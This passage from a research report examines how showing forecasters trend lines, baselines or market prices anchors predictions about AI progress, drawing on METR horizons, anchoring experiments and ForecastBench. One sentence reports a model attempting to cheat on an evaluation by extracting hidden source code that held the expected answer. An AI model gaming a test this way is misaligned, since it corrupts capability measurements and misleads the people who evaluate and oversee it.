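If we treat the experts' median as the average of a large crowd and again assume a pull of 0.4, showing the slower line would hardly change the forecast of 3.4 hours. Showing the faster one would raise it to about 4.4 hours. If the value turns out to be 6.4 hours, this lowers the squared error from 0.83 to 0.30. If it turns out to be 3.5 hours, the squared error rises from almost zero to 0.10. If these are the only two possibilities, showing the faster line lowers the expected error when the probability of 6.4 hours is above about 16%, so it can help even if the organiser thinks 6.4 hours is the less likely outcome. A larger pull would raise this threshold.

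The 3.5 hours from the slower trend may have been close to the truth for only a few weeks. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that measurement holds, the median expert forecast can be at most 0.3 hours too high, but it could be too low by any amount. Naam puts the same model at 4 hours on METR's chart, above all three medians, but FRI's figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes is more precise and probably better.

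The choice of statistical model could matter more than that difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though anything from no increase to 50% is hard to rule out. A 20% increase would put Mythos Preview's horizon at 3.7 hours, so the experts' median would already have been too low in May.

Later models are even harder to score. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also warning, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A forecasting question's rules need to cover such cases before anyone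 can measure the crowd's error.

The panel's longer forecast doesn't fit the explanation that it was anchored to the slower trend line, despite the match between 3.4 and 3.5 hours. The line reaches 8 hours in September 2027, but the median expert expected 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more only in 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of about two and a half to three years. Some panelists may have read "8 hours or more" as a stricter requirement than an 8-hour horizon, and the two medians may belong to different people. But a panel that simply followed the line would have given a much earlier date.

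The 1.5 hours could have been the anchor instead. FRI describes it as the baseline when the survey opened, without stating whether panelists saw it beside the question, as they did with the baselines for FrontierMath and work hours. Even if they all saw it, the pull depends on what they would have answered otherwise:

| Experts' median without the baseline | Pull, measured in hours | Pull, measured in doublings |
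|---|---|---|
| 3.4 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 6.4 hours | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The published median is compatible with every row of the table. Panelists who knew METR's work could have calculated 3.5 hours themselves, which would be using evidence rather than anchoring. Others could have doubled the baseline and added a little, and anyone who answered in the last few days may have seen the Mythos result. FRI could compare answers from before and after 8 May, but a difference might come from learning, anchoring or both. To isolate the effect of the 1.5-hour baseline, FRI would need a randomly chosen comparison group that didn't see it.

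## Showing forecasters a reference: what experiments found

Psychologists have measured anchoring with comparison groups since the 1970s, mostly on general-knowledge questions. In the best-known experiments, people's estimates moved between a quarter of the way and nearly all the way toward a number they had just seen. Estimates tend to move less when the number is plainly random or when people already hold a considered view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, months of debate changed few minds. Hardly any of the experiments are about AI, so a value of *w* for an AI panel can't be taken from them, but their methods can be used to measure it.

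### How far people move

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune to give participants a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. A 55-point difference in the wheel's number therefore moved the median estimate by 20 points, a pull of about 0.36 (20/55). Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

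This experiment had no group that answered without seeing a number. If the numbers shifted answers equally in both directions, participants would have answered about 34% on their own, but the results can't confirm that.

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, added the missing group. Its members estimated each quantity without seeing a number, and the researchers then set the anchors for the other groups at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. For the length of the Mississippi, the median was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after a question about 70 miles, and 1,500 miles after a question about 2,000 miles. Their anchoring index is

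index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index here is 1,200/1,930 = 0.62. Measured against the unanchored group's median, the pull was 0.68 toward the low anchor and 0.58 toward the high one. Although the pulls were similar, the river is about 2,340 miles long, so the high anchor cut the median's error from 1,540 miles to 840, while the low anchor raised it to 2,040.

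Jacowitz and Kahneman also converted anchored estimates into percentiles of the unanchored group's answers. An organiser can do the same to compare anchoring across questions about years, test scores and dollars.

The effect replicates well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), repeated four of the estimation questions in 36 samples and found a significant effect for every question in every sample. Measured in standard deviations, the effects ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, larger than the 0.93 they give for the original study. But the anchoring index was smaller for all four questions:

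| Quantity | Anchors | Index in 1995 | Index in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from San Francisco to New York | 1,500 and 6,000 miles | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Height of Mount Everest | 2,000 and 45,500 feet | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Babies born per day in the United States | 100 and 50,000 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

The 1995 column uses medians and the other uses means, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, a standardised effect is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of the answers, so it can grow while the pull shrinks. An organiser therefore can't use an effect size from a psychology paper as *w*.

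Knowledge of the subject probably explains some of the differences between questions. Klein and colleagues suggest that it may also explain why the effects varied between samples. The anchor had the weakest pull on the question about the distance across the United States, which many Americans know roughly. Lee and Morewedge (2021) describe how knowledge could have this effect. They assume that a judge has a range of plausible values, starts from the end nearer the anchor and doesn't correct far enough. (They call the width of this range noise, but it corresponds to what this report calls stated uncertainty.) Suppose two forecasters see a low anchor, both think a score of 60% most likely, and both stop halfway between the low end of their range and its middle. The one with a range of 40 to 80 answers 50, and the one with a range of 55 to 65 answers 57.5. If AI forecasters behave this way,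 those who state the widest ranges should move most.

### Random and informative numbers

The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 effect sizes. High and low anchors produced answers about 0.8 standard deviations apart, and the effect stayed large after a correction for unpublished studies. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, measured a different quantity, or was only incidentally in view. Incentives and attempts to counter the bias were also associated with smaller effects, which contradicts the 1974 result on payment. Nearly all the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than sampling error, so a single average effect would mean little.

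*Anchoring in Economics* combines 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something, and finds a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies reported. In a famous early study, 55 business students considered paying a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and those with higher digits then offered more. A later team generated the number by rolling dice in front of participants and found no effect. In a similar experiment with social security numbers, about a third of the participants said they thought the number was informative, and the effect was weaker among them than among the rest. This counts against one possible explanation for the different results, that people follow a number only if they suspect it means something.

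Moving toward a number can be reasonable if the number is informative. The wheel's number should have had no effect, because it had nothing to do with the United Nations. But a student who knows little about rivers might reasonably take a question about 2,000 miles as a hint about the answer. In the replication, participants read the anchors as true limits, for example that Chicago has fewer than 5 million people, so they had good reason to use them. AI forecasters also mostly see informative numbers, such as current scores and trend lines. An experiment that only measures how far forecasters move can't show whether they moved too far, because that depends on the errors in their own forecasts and in the reference.

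Withholding the reference doesn't prevent anchoring either, because people also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and didn't raise the result nearly enough. The medians differed by only 1,738, but both were at least 38,000 too low, so a small difference between groups with different starting points doesn't show that their estimates are accurate. An AI forecaster who remembers last year's best score may start from it even if the survey leaves it out.

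The direction of the error is predictable when forecasters see the probability of each step or route to a milestone and have to estimate the overall probability. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, which has a probability of 0.48. Most preferred this to a simple bet with a probability of 0.50. But they preferred the simple bet to drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, which has a probability of 0.52. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the probability of a single draw and adjusting too little. An organiser who splits a milestone into seven necessary steps and shows a 90% chance for each should therefore expect the panel's overall probability to be too high, while one who shows seven alternative routes at 10% each should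 expect it to be too low.

### Reference cases in courts and offices

A common reference can make people agree even when no correct answer exists. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein discuss mock jurors who read the same cases and agreed much more on how severely a company should be punished than on how many dollars it should pay. They argue that this happens because the dollar scale has no upper limit and jurors have no common case to compare with, so each juror picks a starting amount and scales the other awards from it. The psychologist S. S. Stevens had earlier found that people who rate the loudness of tones with any numbers they like give very different numbers, but that most of this variation disappears if the experimenter tells everyone to call one tone 10.

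Employers can use the same idea in performance reviews. In frame-of-reference training, managers practise by rating the same employees, from descriptions or films, and compare their ratings with those of experts. Afterwards, they apply the scale more consistently.

Whether people shown a reference become more accurate depends on what counts as correct. Suppose three jurors all consider a case twice as bad as the reference case. They all answer $2 million if the court tells them the reference case led to an award of $1 million, and $20 million if it tells them $10 million. Their agreement doesn't show which amount is right. It is still worth having in law, because it is unfair if the penalty depends on who sits on the jury. In performance reviews, the standard is the judgment of experts, who may share an error.

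AI benchmarks differ because the outcome eventually becomes known. If every panelist sees that the last model took eight months to gain 20 points, their forecasts may similarly converge. This helps if some of them had misunderstood the scale. But if that model was unrepresentative, their forecasts will share the resulting bias.

### Seeing other people's answers

An organiser can show forecasters each other's answers instead of a trend line or a test score. Two well-known experiments led to different conclusions about whether this makes the crowd more accurate.

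Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich about Swiss geography and crime statistics. The students were in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, some groups saw nothing, some saw the average answer, and some saw everyone's answers. In the groups that saw either, students' answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the groups' combined estimates didn't become more accurate.

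Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, ran a similar experiment online with 1,360 people in groups of 40. Participants answered alone, then revised their answers twice. In the decentralised networks, each person had the same small number of neighbours and saw their average answer, and the group's mean became more accurate. In the centralised networks, everyone saw the answer of one central person, and the mean improved or worsened depending on that answer.

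Showing forecasters their group's mean makes that mean more accurate only if the people closer to the truth hold on to their answers more firmly, as Becker and colleagues found their participants did. Suppose five people forecast 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, the outcome is 70%, and all five see their mean of 40%. If each person moves the same fraction of the way towards the mean, it stays at 40%. If the least accurate person moves 0.6 of the way, the next 0.5, and so on down to 0.2 for the most accurate, the forecasts become 32, 35, 40, 47 and 56%, and their mean rises to 42%. If those fractions are reversed, the mean falls to 38%.

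In a centralised network this condition matters much less. If everyone else moves 0.4 of the way toward the person who answered 60, the mean rises from 40 to 48. If they move toward the person who answered 20 instead, the mean falls to 32. The central person's answer works like a reference value shown to the whole panel.

The two experiments differed in group size, network structure, questions and the way they combined answers. Network structure alone can't explain the results, since the students in Zurich who saw everyone's answers had no central person either. More likely, the link between accuracy and firmness was stronger, or easier to detect, in the larger online experiment. People who know the answer to a question about an everyday quantity are often aware that they know it.

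AI forecasters may lack this advantage. In the survey about AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, and the two groups might have defended their views equally firmly. An organiser who shows forecasters the crowd's median can therefore expect them to disagree less, but has little reason to expect the crowd's forecast to improve.

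### When the average counts shared evidence too often

Even if people give a reference the right weight in their own forecasts, the average of those forecasts gives it too much. In the earlier example, ten forecasters each combine the same public piece of evidence with a private piece of their own. The average gives half its weight to the public piece, although it also draws on ten private ones, and its expected squared error is 110. Giving all 11 pieces equal weight would lower this to about 36, but the organiser sees only the forecasts, not the evidence behind them.

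Asa Palley and Jack Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, recover part of the loss with one more question. Each person gives a forecast and also predicts the average of the other people's forecasts. With *c* for the average forecast and *p* for the average prediction, the simplest version of their correction is

corrected forecast = c + (c − p)

Suppose the public evidence points to a score of 50% and the private evidence to 70% on average. Each person weights the two equally, so *c* is 60. When predicting the others' average, forecasters know that half of it comes from the public 50. For the other half, their best guess at what the others have seen privately is their own forecast, which averages 60. So *p* is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55, and adding the 5-point difference between *c* and *p* to *c* gives a corrected forecast of 65. A full correction would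 add the difference twice to reach 70, but that requires knowing how much weight people gave their private evidence. In the example with ten forecasters, adding the difference once lowers the expected squared error from 110 to 47.5.

The correction moves the crowd forecast away from what everyone knows, including any reference the organiser has shown. It relies on panelists understanding what the others know. If most of them wrongly believe that their colleagues are naive about AI and will forecast too little progress, *p* will be too low for a reason unrelated to shared evidence, and the correction will push the forecast too high. An organiser can calculate the corrected forecast alongside the original and see over several questions whether the correction helps. The existential-risk tournament already asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, so its data may allow this check.

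### Percentages, odds and example risks

Survey designers can unintentionally give respondents reference values. The public's extinction estimates in percentages and in odds differed by a factor of 750,000, much more than any difference in the classic anchoring experiments. But the people who answered in odds had also seen examples of rare events, so the difference could come from the format, the examples or both.

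In the discussion under FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader attributed the difference in answers to the format, because people usually see percentages for events with a chance between 5 and 95%, such as election results, and odds for very unlikely ones, such as winning a lottery. To many people, 0.1% sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, although they are equal. Another reader expected the examples to matter more and suggested swapping them. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%, and another would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If the examples cause the difference, the first group should now give much lower answers than the second.

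Adding the two original combinations of format and examples makes four groups, enough to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples. FRI's two versions alone can't separate them because they differ in both. The total difference between those versions is about 5.9 powers of ten, and the data would fit equally well if the format accounted for 2 of these and the examples for 3.9, or the reverse.

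An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought that the tournament's participants were less affected than the public because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but the first reader replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 instead of a million, their 1% chance of extinction would become 1 in 100,000.

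The result gives less reason to doubt forecasts of milestones that forecasters consider reasonably likely. People have much more experience with a 30% chance than with one in a million, and reducing a 30% forecast by a factor of a million would make it a completely different belief. For rare outcomes, an organiser should test more than one format before publishing a figure.

### Months of debate and little movement

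The public's answers changed enormously with the form of the question, but few participants in FRI's 2022 tournament changed their minds in response to one another's forecasts and arguments, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This was true even of the most active participants, although they could all earn money by persuading others. At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

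Some participants blamed the format of the debate, which took place in written comment threads. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

FRI then tried a more intensive version, which its research director describes in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgment, understood each other's arguments by the end, but the two groups still converged very little. They also didn't expect evidence from the next few years to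 bring them together. They expected the answer to the best single question that would be settled by 2030 to close only about one of the 25 percentage points between them.

The two groups disagreed more about timing than about whether AI is dangerous. The concerned group gave an 88% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

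The pull toward the other side's number was therefore close to zero, while people who have never thought about the Mississippi move more than halfway toward an anchor. Panelists who have published on AI timelines may be just as hard to move, and newcomers to the subject may be much easier. But a small pull doesn't show that either side was right to keep its forecast. By the argument used for differently worded questions, at least one of the two forecasts, 25% and 0.1%, must be more than 12 points away from the best reading of today's evidence. The groups still disagreed after the debate, so an average of their forecasts includes both views, but the debate didn't show which one is better.

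### A baseline that doubled

Forecasts can depend heavily on a background figure, such as LEAP's baseline for the share of work hours assisted by AI. Panelists were shown a baseline of 2%, which was later put at 4.1%. For 2030, the median expert forecast 18% and the median member of the public 10%.

The correction changes how the forecast looks even if the forecast stays the same. The median expert predicted nine times the level shown in the survey, but Murphy and colleagues now describe the 18% as roughly four times the current level. Whether panelists would also have answered differently depends on how they used the baseline:

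| How the median expert used the baseline | Forecast after seeing 4.1% instead of 2% |
|---|---|
| Ignored it | 18% |
| Moved toward it with a pull of 0.4, in percentage points | 18.8% |
| Added 16 points to it | 20.1% |
| Moved toward it with a pull of 0.4, in doublings | 24% |
| Multiplied it by nine | 36.9% |

A forecaster who adds to the baseline or multiplies it builds a new estimate on top of it, instead of moving an existing estimate toward a reference. Any error in the baseline then carries over in full to the forecast, and in the last row it grows ninefold. This is a greater danger than ordinary anchoring when a quantity starts small and grows fast, as AI revenue and AI use have done.

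FRI could still measure the effect without showing anyone a false number. It could randomly split a new sample in two, show one half the low end of the published range (1.6%) and the other half the high end (6.6%), and tell both that estimates vary. If each doubling of the baseline shifted forecasts by 0.4 doublings, the two medians would differ by a factor of about 1.8, for example 17% and 30%. If panelists multiplied the baseline to get their forecasts, the medians would differ by a factor of about 4.1, the same as the two baselines.

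### Language models that see the market price

The largest recent test of forecasts made with and without a reference involves AI systems rather than people. ForecastBench, an FRI project, scores language models and human forecasters on the same kinds of questions. Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these questions, forecasters on the main leaderboard see the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. FRI also runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without.

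*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, compares 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect forecasts earn 100. The median score was 51.5 without the price (a Brier score of about 0.24) and 68.1 with it (about 0.10), and 29 of the 30 runs improved. But submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9 (about 0.08).

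This fits the rule that a weak forecaster should move almost all the way toward a good reference. Seeing the market price made the models much more accurate, but they lost some of that gain by departing from the price. Of the 527 leaderboard entries with enough resolved questions, 442 also did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

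The median forecast of 39 superforecasters did better against the market than almost any AI system. On 57 resolved questions, its Brier score was 0.083, better than the 0.100 scored by the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters had seen only an older price, so they probably added information or judgment of their own. The difference is significant by an ordinary test but not by the stricter one, and with so few questions it could be partly luck. Because all the superforecasters saw the older price, nobody can calculate how much it moved their forecasts.

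In 77 of 531 sets of forecasts, the correlation with the market price was above 0.95. Averaging such forecasts across a crowd of models mostly reproduces the price, including any error in it. Dominus warns that resemblance to the price doesn't prove copying, because a system may have looked up a newer price or reached the same view from the same news.

Averaging a forecast with the reference may work better than showing the reference to the forecaster. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave two language models the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own forecasts. The revisions improved accuracy by 17 to 28%, but averaging each model's original forecast with the human median improved it more.

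### A procedure that measures the pull

An organiser who wants forecasters to see a reference can find out what it does by collecting two forecasts from each person and varying the reference at random. Suppose a panel of 300 forecasts a benchmark score. Everyone first gives a forecast and a range without seeing any number from the organiser. A random third then sees a slower trend line that reaches 60%, another third sees a faster one that reaches 80%, and the rest see neither. All 300 may revise. The averages might look like this:

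| Group | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 50% | 51% |
| Slower trend, 60% | 50% | 54.6% |
| Faster trend, 80% | 50% | 62.6% |

The references are 20 points apart and the revised averages are 8 points apart, so the pull is 8/20, or 0.4. The group without a reference also moved by a point, just from thinking again. In a survey that showed everyone the same trend line, this shift would have looked like part of the reference's effect.

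**The first forecast** is the only record of what the panel believed before the organiser influenced it. It also makes the measurement more precise. If revised forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated pull in this example has a standard error of 20 × √(2/100) / 20 = 0.14. If each person's change from first to revised forecast has a standard deviation of only 10 points, comparing changes instead halves the standard error to 0.07. The main drawback is the extra time. LEAP's experts already spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so an organiser might ask for two forecasts on only a few important questions. People may also defend a number they have written down, which would make the measured pull smaller than in a survey that shows the reference first. A fourth group that sees the reference before its first forecast would show whether this happens, but it needs another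 hundred people.

The panel should see the reference number with its source, its date, exactly what it measures and how uncertain it is. For the work-hours question, that would have meant showing a range instead of a single 2%. This information helps people decide how far to move their forecasts, and their written reasons can show whether they considered the source or only the number. Reading it takes some time, and the organiser has to check the figure carefully. Asking people whether they already knew the figure takes one more click and identifies those whose first forecast wasn't independent of it.

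Calculating a pull for each person from their first and revised forecasts can easily mislead. Someone whose first answer was unusually low by chance will tend to give a higher one the second time, which looks like movement toward a high reference. If forecasts on a question have a variance of 120, of which 36 is occasion noise, and people answer afresh the second time, comparing each person's movement with their distance from the reference gives a pull of 36/120 = 0.3 even if everyone ignored the reference. Individual scores are unreliable for other reasons too, as Röseler, Weber and colleagues conclude from more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*. Calculating the pull for a whole group from randomly assigned references avoids both problems.

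When panelists are randomly split between two references, both references should be honest and far apart, such as trend lines from different periods or the two ends of a published range. If the references differ by 5 points instead of 20, the standard error of the pull is four times as large. Some panelists will see a worse reference than others, and their revised forecasts may be less accurate as a result. Publishing the average of the first forecasts as the main result, with each group's revised average beside it, protects the crowd forecast from this.

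Once the outcome is known, the organiser can score the first crowd forecast, the revised forecasts and the references themselves. If the benchmark in the example reaches 70%, the first forecast has a squared error of 400. The forecast revised after seeing the slower trend has a squared error of 237, and the one revised after seeing the faster trend has 55. Each trend line alone has 100, so the panel that saw the faster trend improved on it, but the panel that saw the slower trend would have done better to copy it. Over many questions, these scores show whether the panel adds anything to the references it receives, though a single outcome can't show which trend line to use next time.

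A small panel has too few people for all of this. With 30 people in three groups of ten, the standard error of the pull would be about 0.22 even when the organiser compares changes, which is too large to distinguish a weak pull from a strong one. The organiser can instead skip the random split, collect forecasts without showing a reference, and average the result with the reference at a weight chosen beforehand.
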